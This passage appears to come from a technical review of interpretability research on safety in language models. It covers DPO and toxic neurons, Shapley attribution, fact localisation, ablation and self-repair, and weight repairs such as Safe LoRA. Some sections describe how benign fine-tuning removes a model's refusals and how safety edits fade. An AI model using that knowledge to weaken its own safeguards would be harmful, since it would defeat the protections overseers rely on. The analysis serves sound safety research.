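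However, many of the same neurons changed when Chen and colleagues trained the model to be helpful instead. Copying the helpful model's activations into these shared neurons made the safe model more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. If the same neurons affect both safety and helpfulness, editing them to strengthen refusal is likely to make the model less helpful.

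## How much of a toxicity reduction a few neurons explain

Chen and colleagues needed about 20,000 neurons per model to reproduce most of a safety gain. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) proposed a far smaller set for toxicity, arguing in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* that DPO makes GPT-2 medium less toxic by lowering the activations of a few toxic MLP neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Beyond Toxic Neurons* and concluded that such neurons explain only a small part of the reduction. Andrew Lee, the first author of the original paper, joined them for the 2025 version of their study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which covers four models.

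### The case for a few toxic neurons

Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores a text by a weighted sum of the model's activations, on the last layer's residual stream. They used a collection of about 560,000 comments labelled as toxic or not, and the probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Its weights form a vector that points towards toxicity. They then picked the 128 neurons whose columns in the second MLP matrix point most nearly in the same direction. The columns they list mostly match swear words and insults. Subtracting a multiple of just one of these columns from the last layer's stream lowered GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, while DPO lowered it to 0.208.

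DPO hardly changed the toxic columns themselves, but it lowered the activations of their neurons. Lee and colleagues traced the drop to a small shift in the residual stream, away from the inputs that activate the toxic neurons. The shift comes from tiny weight changes in many neurons of earlier layers. Most of those neurons' columns moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but they still contribute to it because GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a small negative activation. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and DPO moves its column by 0.02 along some direction, its output moves by 0.002 the other way.

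To confirm the account, Lee and colleagues multiplied the incoming weights of seven toxic neurons in the DPO-trained model by ten. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and perplexity stayed the same. The experiment shows that the toxic neurons still work after DPO. It is weaker evidence that DPO acts through them, because these neurons promote swear words, and amplifying their input tenfold might make any model more toxic.

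### Patching the effects of DPO into the original model

Yang and colleagues used the models before and after DPO as a reference pair. They did this for GPT-2 medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, and trained a toxicity probe for each. If ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and a neuron has the average activation m and the column v, its change is

Δ = (m_before v_before − m_after v_after) · ŵ

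A positive Δ means the neuron writes less toxicity after DPO. For example, if a neuron's column has a component of 0.4 along ŵ and its activation falls from 0.5 to 0.3, its Δ is 0.08. A neuron whose column points away from toxicity can also have a positive Δ. If the component is −0.4 and the activation rises from −0.10 to −0.05, the amount the neuron writes towards toxicity falls from 0.04 to 0.02.

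These numbers describe what changed but not what caused the fall in toxicity. For that, Yang and colleagues took the original model, set chosen neurons to their average activations after DPO, and measured toxicity again on 1,199 prompts that provoke abuse. The share of the effect that these neurons explain is

share = (original − patched) / (original − DPO)

GPT-2's toxicity was 0.545 before DPO and 0.210 after it. Patching the 256 neurons best aligned with the probe lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.465, which is 24% of DPO's reduction (0.080/0.335). The same number of neurons explained 16% of the reduction on Mistral, 3% on Llama and 2.5% on Gemma. Under a narrower definition that includes only neurons whose columns match toxic words, the share was 20% on GPT-2 and less than 2% on the other models.

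The GPT-2 result gives the original account some support, because the 256 neurons explain 24% of the toxicity reduction but make up only 0.26% of the model's MLP neurons. Most of the reduction evidently comes from elsewhere, though, and on Llama and Gemma nearly all of it does.

The figure also varies with the method. Before the 2025 version, the same team estimated the share by adding up projections instead of patching, and reported 31.8% in *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024) and 4.9% in *Beyond Toxic Neurons*. Such a percentage means little without the definition of a toxic neuron and the measure of the effect.

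The neurons that Chen and colleagues found explain far more of what DPO did to their models. They chose neurons by how much the activations changed, regardless of what the columns encoded, and the words that matched their top neurons were unrelated to safety. A search for neurons with toxic columns would probably have missed many of these neurons. Chen and colleagues also limited the training to rescaling MLP activations, so the whole effect had to pass through MLP neurons.

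### Why a share can exceed 100%

DPO made between 52% and 58% of the neurons write less along the toxicity direction and made the rest write more. Yang and colleagues describe this as a balance between opposing effects. Random changes would also produce a nearly even split. In the appendix, the change in a neuron's activation had almost no correlation with how toxic its column was (0.004 or less on every model), which suggests that much of the change was random. The net reduction may come from a slight bias across a great many small, mostly random changes.

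Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that moved away from toxicity into four groups, according to whether the column points towards or away from toxicity and whether the original activation was positive or negative. These two signs allow only four combinations, so it is unsurprising that every model has the same four groups. They learned more by patching the groups into the original model one after another. The table gives the share of the DPO effect that each group added, calculated from the paper's toxicity scores.

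| Group, in the order added (%) | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic column, positive activation | 41 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Anti-toxic column, negative activation | 57 | 9 | 55 | 62 |
| Toxic column, negative activation | 7 | 29 | 12 | 22 |
| Anti-toxic column, positive activation | 16 | 44 | 19 | 32 |
| All four groups | 121 | 85 | 94 | 117 |

Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding. With all four groups patched, GPT-2's toxicity fell by 0.406, from 0.545 to 0.139, which is 121% of the 0.335 reduction from DPO. Llama's fell by 0.218, from 0.496 to 0.278, which is 85% of the 0.255 reduction from DPO, which brought it to 0.241. The share for Mistral is less certain because the paper gives its toxicity after DPO as 0.191 in one table and 0.221 in another. Using 0.221 gives a share of 129%.

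A share above 100% is possible because the four groups leave out every neuron that moved towards toxicity. Suppose DPO lowers a toxicity score by 5 points because some neurons lower it by 8 and others raise it by 3. Patching only the neurons that lower it gives a drop of 8, which is 160% of DPO's effect, and the others account for −60%. Yang and colleagues give the same explanation, and they checked it by patching only the neurons that moved towards toxicity. The score rose on all four models, for instance from 0.488 to 0.686 on Gemma. On GPT-2 it rose to 0.853, but perplexity also rose from about 22 to over 400, so part of the higher score may come from damage to the model.

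Damage to the model could also raise a share above 100%. Yang and colleagues measured an F1 score, which is how much the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlap with the real ones. Patching all four groups lowered GPT-2's F1 from 0.193 to 0.170, whereas it was 0.195 after DPO. The other models lost between 0.01 and 0.02. Perplexity hardly changed, which is evidence against severe damage, but some of the extra reduction in toxicity may still come from poorer text, as it did in the centring test for ProFS.

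### Why the order matters

On Llama, the first group added 3% and the last added 44%, but the projections suggest that all four groups contribute about equally. A threshold could produce this pattern. Suppose a classifier flags a text if the stream's component along the toxicity direction is above 1. The component starts at 3, and each group lowers it by 0.6. After three groups it is 1.2, and the classifier still flags the text. The fourth group lowers it to 0.6, so the whole effect appears when the last group is added, whichever group that is.

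When components are redundant, how much each one explains depends on the order in which they are added. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the toy function d = a + b − ab. If a and b are both 1, d is 1, but d is also 1 if only one of them is 1 and the other is 0. Whichever is added first therefore explains 100% of the output, and the other adds nothing.

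Yang and colleagues patched the groups in only one order, so the table can't show which of these patterns applies. Their results for Mistral show that the neurons' effects aren't additive. The first group contains about 71,000 neurons and explains 2% of the effect, while the 256 neurons best aligned with the probe explain 16%. Some of the 256 lie outside the first group, which may account for part of the difference. But if the effects were additive, 71,000 neurons that all moved away from toxicity should have explained more than 2%.

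Large interactions between components also occur in other kinds of model. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) examined transformers trained on biological data. The sum of the components' separate effects differed measurably from the total effect in 10 of 16 comparisons, and the median lower bound on the gap was 72.5% of the total effect.

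### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, removes the dependence on order by averaging over all possible orders. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applies it to attention heads, where it is the average improvement from switching a head on. In general, let v(S) be the effect of patching the set S out of n components. The Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S with i) − v(S))

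where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In the function from Liu and colleagues, a adds 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its value is ½, and so is that of b. In the threshold example, each group comes last in a quarter of the orders and gets a quarter of the effect. The values always add up to the total.

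The results for Gemma allow a rough calculation with two groups of neurons, those that moved away from toxicity and those that moved towards it. Patching the first group lowers toxicity by 0.228, and patching the second raises it by 0.198. The DPO model, which lowers toxicity by 0.243, can stand in for patching both groups, although DPO also changes the attention heads.

| Order (share of the DPO effect, %) | Neurons moving away | Neurons moving towards |
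|---|---|---|
| "Away" group first | 94 | 6 |
| "Towards" group first | 181 | −81 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 138 | −38 |

The share of the toxicity reduction explained by the neurons moving away from toxicity nearly doubles when they come second, because they then also undo the harm that the other group causes by itself.

Each added component doubles the number of measurements an exact calculation needs. The four groups form 16 possible sets, and Yang and colleagues already tested five, counting the original model, so eleven more measurements per model would be enough. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 2¹⁴⁴ sets, or about 2 × 10⁴³. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) therefore samples random orders, and stops sampling a head once it is clear whether the head helps or harms. Liu and colleagues avoid patching by accumulating gradients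 along each path through the network. The contributions they calculate also add up exactly, and match the Shapley values in the toy model, but they tested the method on image classifiers and a model of the retina, not on language models.

The Shapley value also depends on what replaces a component when it is left out. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) notes that researchers disagree about what should replace a missing input. With a reference pair, the obvious replacement is the activation in the original model. With a single model, the editor has to choose between zero, an average and the activation from another prompt, and each can give a different ranking.

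A more serious problem is that an average can hide what a component does. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied a well-known circuit of 26 heads that helps GPT-2 small choose the right one of two names to complete a sentence. Disabling the circuit, by replacing its heads' activations with those from a different prompt, cut the model's preference for the right name by 4.75. Disabling all 144 heads cut it by only 3.68, so the circuit's share of the total effect is 129%. The other 118 heads raise the preference by 1.44 when the circuit works and lower it by 1.08 when it is disabled. Their Shapley value is the average of 1.44 and −1.08, or 0.18, so they look almost irrelevant even though they have a considerable effect in both cases.

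The Shapley value is often the wrong number for an editor. Someone who changes only one group in the original model gets the effect of changing that group first. The Shapley value averages this effect with the group's effects in models where other groups have already changed, which the editor may never build.

### What training changed and what an editor could change

DPO changed nearly every weight in these models by a tiny amount, but an edit can achieve the same reduction in toxicity without doing so. ProFS removes a few directions from the upper MLP blocks. Lee and colleagues reversed the effect of DPO by scaling the incoming weights of seven neurons, although DPO had left those weights almost unchanged.

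Yang and colleagues' own edit uses only the probe and the original model's activations. It takes a chosen share of the neurons, starting with those best aligned with the probe, and shifts each one's activation by 1% in the direction that reduces toxicity. For a neuron with a toxic column, for example, an activation of 0.50 becomes 0.495, and one of −0.100 becomes −0.101. The table compares editing 55% of the neurons with DPO.

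| Model | Original toxicity | DPO | Edit | F1 after DPO | F1 after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

The edit matches or beats DPO on toxicity and does worse on F1. It worked nearly as well when Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with the difference between the average embeddings of five rude words and five friendly ones. They write that these results "validate our understanding of DPO", but DPO moved nearly half of the neurons towards toxicity, whereas the edit moves every neuron it touches away from it. The results show that many small, coordinated shifts are enough to reduce toxicity, but they don't show that DPO works this way.

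It is also unclear why the edit works. On all four models, shifting 50% of the neurons by 5% reduced toxicity less than shifting 55% of them by 1%. The edit even worked on the neurons with the smallest activations, where a 1% change is tiny. The paper's projection formula defines activations as averages over prompts, so the edit may hold each neuron at a fixed value near its average. The neurons would then stop responding to the input, and the number of neurons edited would matter more than the size of the shift. However, perplexity barely changed, which is evidence against this explanation because freezing half of a model's neurons should do visible damage.

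A control with the shift set to zero would settle the question. Patching the four groups also uses average activations, so it needs a similar control. Setting the same neurons to their averages from before DPO would show how much of the 121% on GPT-2 is due to DPO.

If the edit multiplies each activation by a constant, a developer could save it as a standard checkpoint by scaling the neurons' columns. A neuron with a toxic column and a negative average activation would then have its column scaled up by 1%, so it would add slightly more toxicity than before on prompts that make its activation positive.

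An effect that involves most of the neurons may still involve only a few directions. Raina and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO pushes activations along a small number of directions (low-rank steering), because its gradient depends only on the difference between the output vectors of the preferred and rejected answers. *Alignment may be localized*, a LessWrong post, reports a similar result for a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Copying a low-rank approximation of the tuned model's mid-layer activations into the base model kept nearly the full effect on its preferences. A layer's activations also reflect the output of earlier layers, so this result does not show that training changed mainly the middle layers.

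The number of directions also affects which neurons count as toxic. When Yang and colleagues replaced the single probe on GPT-2 with three toxic directions, 74.7% of the columns pointed towards toxicity along at least one of them and away from it along another. The neurons no longer fell into consistent groups, so they kept the single probe.

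## What deleting or locating a component can prove

Facts are a good test case for claims about location. Each fact has a known right answer, so it is easy to check whether an edit has replaced it. Researchers have also proposed methods for finding the layers that store a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work better at the layers where a fact seems to be stored, and found almost no connection.

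### Locating a fact and rewriting it

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching used to locate facts in a model. In one example, a model given "The Space Needle is in the city of" assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. The experimenter then repeats the noisy run but restores the original MLP outputs at a few adjacent layers. If the probability rises to 0.462, restoring those layers has recovered half of the lost probability, so their tracing score is 0.5. A high score means that information about the answer passes through those layers.

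ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) rewrites a fact by changing the second MLP matrix W in one layer. Let k be the vector of neuron activations at the last token of the subject. A search by gradient descent finds an output v* that would make the model give the new answer. In its simplest form, the edit is

ΔW = (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

which makes (W + ΔW)k equal to v*. (ROME itself adjusts the formula, using statistics from other subjects to disturb them less.) Meng and colleagues, who developed both methods, chose to edit early layers because average tracing scores were highest there.

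Hase and colleagues edited 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already produced correctly, testing each edit at nine layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, edits worked slightly worse on facts with higher tracing scores (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing score raised this only to 94.8%.

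However, ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variance is therefore probably between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain. The paper's further experiments are a fairer test. They used four editing methods, including fine-tuning one layer or five, and five tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much of it for another predictor to explain, but the tracing score added at most 3.2 percentage points.

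An edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact, because the residual stream adds up what every layer writes to it. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together write 4 units towards "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that writes 9 units towards "Rome" changes the answer, even though the weights that produced "Seattle" are intact. Hase and colleagues suggest that edits override stored information in this way: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this hypothesis, and they find it surprising because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

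They don't conclude that tracing is useless, since it shows where information about the answer passes through the model, even if that isn't where an edit will work best. Their evidence covers only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### Later tests of location

Tracing is a better guide when its results are averaged over many facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared ordinary language models with models that fill in masked words in any order. In both kinds, tracing pointed to the early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, and edits also worked best in roughly that region. The two ranges did not match exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing edits.

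For a single fact, tracing is less reliable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traces the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared ways of choosing the layer to edit on several sets of facts. On one of the harder sets, with GPT-2 XL, edit accuracy was 0.89 when each fact had its own best layer, 0.83 when all facts shared the best single layer, and 0.69 when tracing guided the choice. The first two figures are somewhat inflated, because Datta and colleagues picked those layers using the test facts. They also found that a layer chosen using other facts usually works well.

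The problem extends beyond facts. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model, starting with ITI's fixed vectors. Steering the 16 attention heads that best separate true from false answers worked much better than steering 16 random ones. This comparison seems to be the control that a claim about location needs.

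They then replaced ITI's vectors with rank-one weight changes, trained to favour true answers and restricted to the same heads. The changes at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training the output matrices of all 1,024 heads, but the changes at the random heads often did equally well. They tried 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of them were each enough alone. If those 24 are typical, about 200 heads could each control the model's truthfulness.

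Wang and Veitch suggest why the original control was misleading. ITI computes its vectors from the same activations it uses to choose the heads, so a head that separates the answers poorly also gets a poor vector. The control therefore compared good edits at some heads with bad edits at others. The same problem could affect Steer2Edit, which also derives both its scores and its edits from average activations. But Wang and Veitch trained their edits, so their result is weaker evidence about formulas that only amplify or remove a component's existing output.

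Even a component that beats a random control may not be the only one that would work. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) selected small sets of neurons that predict whether Gemma 3 4B will answer a question wrongly. Of the 22 neurons they selected on three datasets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons they had not selected. Repeating the search on resampled data gave sets with an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.45 to 0.69.

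Suppressing the selected neurons lowered the model's accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues report that this drop is larger than the random control's, but accuracy also fell to 48.2% in the control, so more than half of the drop may have nothing to do with the choice of neurons. Their significance test compared suppression with no suppression, not with the control.

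### Where location does matter

All these studies have to infer where a model stores something, but in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the location themselves. They trained two models on profiles of fictional people from an existing dataset, with email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. Training on each group of people could change only a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then tested whether existing methods for making a model forget information changed the right weights.

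Each method's score was the probability that a weight holding the information showed more sign of editing than a weight not holding it, so 0.5 is chance. On the smaller model's email addresses, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a simple method that was given the information's location scored 0.915. Judged by the models' answers alone, the two methods were almost equally good at making the models forget.

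The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models again on other people's details. Models edited with the method that was given the location then leaked the fewest email addresses, but for numerical details such as phone numbers, that method did no better than the best existing one. Knowing the location may therefore matter more for whether an edit lasts than for whether it works at first. The refusal edits that largely disappeared after ordinary fine-tuning had also passed their initial tests. But storing information in randomly scattered weights is artificial, and a normally trained model may have no such well-defined location.

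The choice of components matters more when an edit touches only a few of them. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares causally selected components with random sets of the same size, using the same intervention on both. When the sets were small or medium-sized, intervening on the selected components generally reduced scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, much more than intervening on random ones. The gap narrowed in several cases with larger sets, because a large random set is likely to include some of the relevant components. A random control is therefore most informative when repeated at several sizes.

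Deletion seems a better test of a component's responsibility for a behaviour than a trained edit, because it can't give the component a new function. But deleting a component also changes what the rest of the model computes.

### Layers that compensate

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the score of the model's most likely next token. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on other prompts. In a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, tested on 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

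When an attention layer is removed, later layers make up for the loss. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. In the examples studied, removing one attention layer led attention layer 20 to add more to the most likely token's score than before. Late MLP layers normally lower that score, and after the removal they lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

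Ablation can therefore badly understate what a component does. If a layer adds 10 to a score and the rest of the model compensates for 7 when the layer is deleted, the score drops by only 3. Compensation was incomplete on average, so ablation still gives some indication of importance, but it can rank components in the wrong order.

McGrath and colleagues describe two simple mechanisms that would completely hide a component's effect. Suppose a component adds 5 to a score. In erasure, a later component subtracts whatever the first one adds, so the total is 0 whether or not the first is deleted. In self-repair, the later component adds nothing until the first is deleted and then adds the 5 itself, so the total is 5 either way.

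Work on GPT-2 small seems to show the second mechanism. In the circuit that chooses between two names, three heads are mainly responsible for writing the right one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that deleting these three lowers the right name's original lead of 2.57 over the wrong one by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Deleting the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

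Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in every measurement that examines one component of the intact model at a time. They therefore measure the effect of ablating each head before and after deleting the main heads, and rank the heads by how much that effect grows. This method scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

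### Ablation as a dose

Deleting a component lets us compare only two states of the model, so it cannot show how a later component behaves between them. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) instead vary the signal in small steps. They ask a model whether a statement is true or false, and pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the attribute it asserts.

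In each model they studied, one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the signal that decides the answer. Suppose such a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint, 3, favours neither answer. If a is the neuron's normal activation on a statement, m is the midpoint and v is the value that the experimenter sets, the dose is

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

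A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 makes it neutral, and −1 gives it the activation of the opposite statement. The usual ways of deleting a neuron give very different doses:

| Treatment of the neuron | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Leave unchanged (5 or 1) | +1 | +1 |
| Set to the midpoint (3) | 0 | 0 |
| Set to zero | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Set to a dataset mean of 3.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
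| Swap with the partner statement | −1 | −1 |

Setting the neuron to zero more than reverses its signal on the true statement, but strengthens its signal on the false one. Any constant value removes the neuron's information about which statement it is processing, but the chosen value can still push the model towards one answer.

Replacing an activation with a mean works better on average, but not on every pair. If the two activations are 3.2 and 2.8, the midpoint is still 3, but setting the neuron to 3.5 gives a dose of +2.5 on the first statement. In the experiments, replacement with the mean produced doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude. Copying activations from randomly chosen statements gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether the chosen statement is true or false.

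Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later components contribute at each dose. They set the core neurons, replaced one later component's activation with its value on the partner statement, and recorded how far the correct answer's lead fell. (The partner's core neurons received the same dose.) A positive contribution E supports the correct answer and a negative one opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1, most components followed the law

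E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the contribution at the neutral dose, and γ says how strongly the contribution depends on the core signal. If γ is positive, the component is a relay, which passes the signal on. If γ is negative, it is a counterweight.

A counterweight with own = 0.1 and γ = −0.5 contributes 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 in the unchanged model, so it works against the correct answer. It contributes 0.1 at a dose of 0 and 0.6 at a dose of −1. γ is the same at every dose, and the component was already responding to the core signal before the experiment. Someone who sees only the change from −0.4 to 0.1 might wrongly conclude that the component started compensating only during the experiment.

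A component that switches on only once the signal is gone could also move from −0.4 to 0.1. The two accounts differ at intermediate doses. At +0.5, the law predicts −0.15, but a component that had not yet switched on would still be at −0.4.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +0.5 and −0.5. The typical prediction error was 9% of the component's range. This is good evidence that the response is smooth, but it does not show that the response is exactly linear. Beyond −1, the response levels off and the law no longer holds.

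Of the 81 later components and directions tested (54 were MLP neurons), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That ratio may not hold elsewhere, because the only directions tested were ones whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

### Opposition before deletion or help after it

On this account, apparent self-repair is a weakening of suppression that was already present. This fits part of the Hydra effect well. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers normally suppress the most likely token, and that at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from these layers suppressing it less.

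Ahmad and colleagues also tested the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which are a harder case. They changed the dose of two of the main heads and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven of the ten, including five backups, followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest, with a slope of −0.89, was a head already known for suppressing whatever the model is about to predict. The strongest backup had a slope of −0.13, and two other backups hardly responded.

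These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Gong and colleagues. Suppose a head has own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5. Its contribution is 0 in the intact model and 0.5 once the main signal is neutral. Ablating it in the intact model would suggest that it does nothing, so it would look like a dormant backup, even though it was responding to the main heads from the start. The measurements Gong and colleagues propose would still help find such a head. The disagreement is mainly about whether anything in the head changes when the main heads are removed.

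The main evidence for the dose account comes from true-or-false answers, read at a single token, in four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral). The GPT-2 experiment adds one small model and ten heads. Ahmad and colleagues accept that some components may switch on only after a deletion, since their work does not rule this out. Their results show that a rise in a component's contribution after deletion is not enough to demonstrate self-repair. It is not yet known whether counterweights explain compensation in longer, free-form answers.

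### Consequences for a permanent edit

Someone who saves a deletion as a checkpoint also chooses how large the change is, usually without measuring it. A projection such as the one in ProFS sets a matrix's output along the chosen direction to zero. If that output averages 5 on toxic text and 1 on ordinary text, setting it to zero does more than remove the difference between the two, because zero is below both averages. This may still suit an editor who only wants less toxicity.

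A neutral edit would set the output to 3, which is harder to save in the weights because many models have no bias term to hold a constant. Results from mean replacement can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a saved projection, even if both target the same direction, so the editor has to test the actual checkpoint.

The measured effect of a deletion also combines the component's direct contribution with the response of other components to its removal. Suppose a component adds 2 to the correct answer's lead, and deleting it causes another component to stop subtracting 0.5. The lead falls by 1.5. This is the right number for predicting how the edited model will behave, because the other component's response is now a permanent part of the model, but the deleted component's direct contribution was 2.

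An experimenter can estimate both a component's direct effect and how much later components compensate for its loss by deleting it twice, once normally and once with the later components held at their original outputs. In a similar test, Gong and colleagues deleted the main heads and froze the backup heads that their method had found. The correct name's lead fell sharply, which shows that those backups had been compensating for much of the loss.

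Compensation also makes single deletions a poor guide to edits that remove several components. A component may seem unimportant because another can replace it, and removing both may then do far more damage than the separate tests predicted. Separate tests can also overestimate the combined damage. If two components are successive steps in the same process, deleting either one breaks it, and deleting the other as well adds little. As in the toxicity experiments, where the results depended on order, the only safe approach is to measure the effect of changing the whole intended set.

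The random ablations for CBSE matched only the number of components, but random controls need to match more than that. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control to check that their method's results depend on which heads they delete. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the main heads in how much their deletion damaged the behaviour and changed the model's output, and in how deep they were in the network. When they deleted these sets instead, the method's average score for finding the backups was 0.40, slightly worse than chance. A similar control for a safety edit would help separate the effect of removing particular components from the effect of disturbing the model by the same amount.

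A component that passes such a test may still be needed for ordinary tasks. A common way to separate safety from general ability is to score each weight's importance to both, as Wei and colleagues did in 2024, and look for weights that matter mainly to one. Scores computed only on the intact model can miss a component that becomes important to either one after the edit, so they are worth recomputing on the edited checkpoint.

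## Repairing fine-tuned models with and without reference models

People who fine-tune a model for their own task often weaken its safety unintentionally. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset with no harmful examples. The share of harmful requests the model did not refuse rose from 3% to 87%. The original safety behaviour may be recoverable, because *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that further training of reasoning models masks their safety mechanisms without removing them.

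Three methods from 2024 edit a model's weights after fine-tuning to make it safe again. *Safe LoRA* compares a chat model with the base model it was developed from. *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) builds a reference model that is safer than the original, and *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) uses no reference model. All three papers tested models that are now old, so later tests matter more than their original scores.

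A successful repair may have removed the parameters that made the model harmful, or it may have undone much of the fine-tuning, including the useful part. Task scores help distinguish the two. Suppose fine-tuning raises the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 45% and the task score from 30 to 50, and a repair then brings them to 15% and 45. The repair has restored 75% of the lost safety and lost 25% of the task gain. If the two percentages were equal, the repair might only have moved the model part of the way back to the original. The comparison is rough, because neither measure changes in proportion to the weights, and it works only for tasks that the original model did badly.

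### LoRA and the projection in Safe LoRA

Many users adapt large models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original matrix W and trains an addition to it, ΔW = BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. An attention matrix in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together have only 65,536. Users can store this pair, called an adapter, separately, or they can add BA to W and save a standard checkpoint. They can do the same with a corrected adapter.

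Because W stays frozen, deleting the adapter restores the original model's safety and task score. A repair method is therefore worth using only if it keeps some of the task gain from fine-tuning.

Safe LoRA relies on a ready-made reference pair. Meta published both Llama-2-7B and its chat version, so anyone can subtract one from the other, matrix by matrix:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

Hsu and colleagues treat V as the result of safety training, although it also contains everything else that chat training changed. They got very similar repairs when they replaced the base model with a chat model that they had fine-tuned on harmful examples. For each matrix with an adapter, the method does the following:

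1. Project the user's update onto V, which gives CΔW.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW, treating each matrix as one long vector.
3. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, leave it alone.

Low similarity means the update departs from the directions that chat training used, and Hsu and colleagues hypothesise that such departures cause the loss of safety. In their summarisation experiment, a threshold of 0.35 selected 7 of Llama 2's 64 adapted matrices.

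The usual formula for projecting onto the column space of V is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. To avoid computing the inverse, Hsu and colleagues normally use C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. This takes 0.009 seconds instead of 2.2.

### Why the fast formula is not a projection

For V = (3, 4)ᵀ, the norm is 5 and C has the rows (1.8, 2.4) and (2.4, 3.2). Multiplying V by C gives (15, 20), or 5V, so C has an eigenvalue of 5. A projection can only have eigenvalues of 0 and 1, because projecting twice must give the same result as projecting once. Dividing by ‖V‖² instead of ‖V‖ would have given a true projection in this example.

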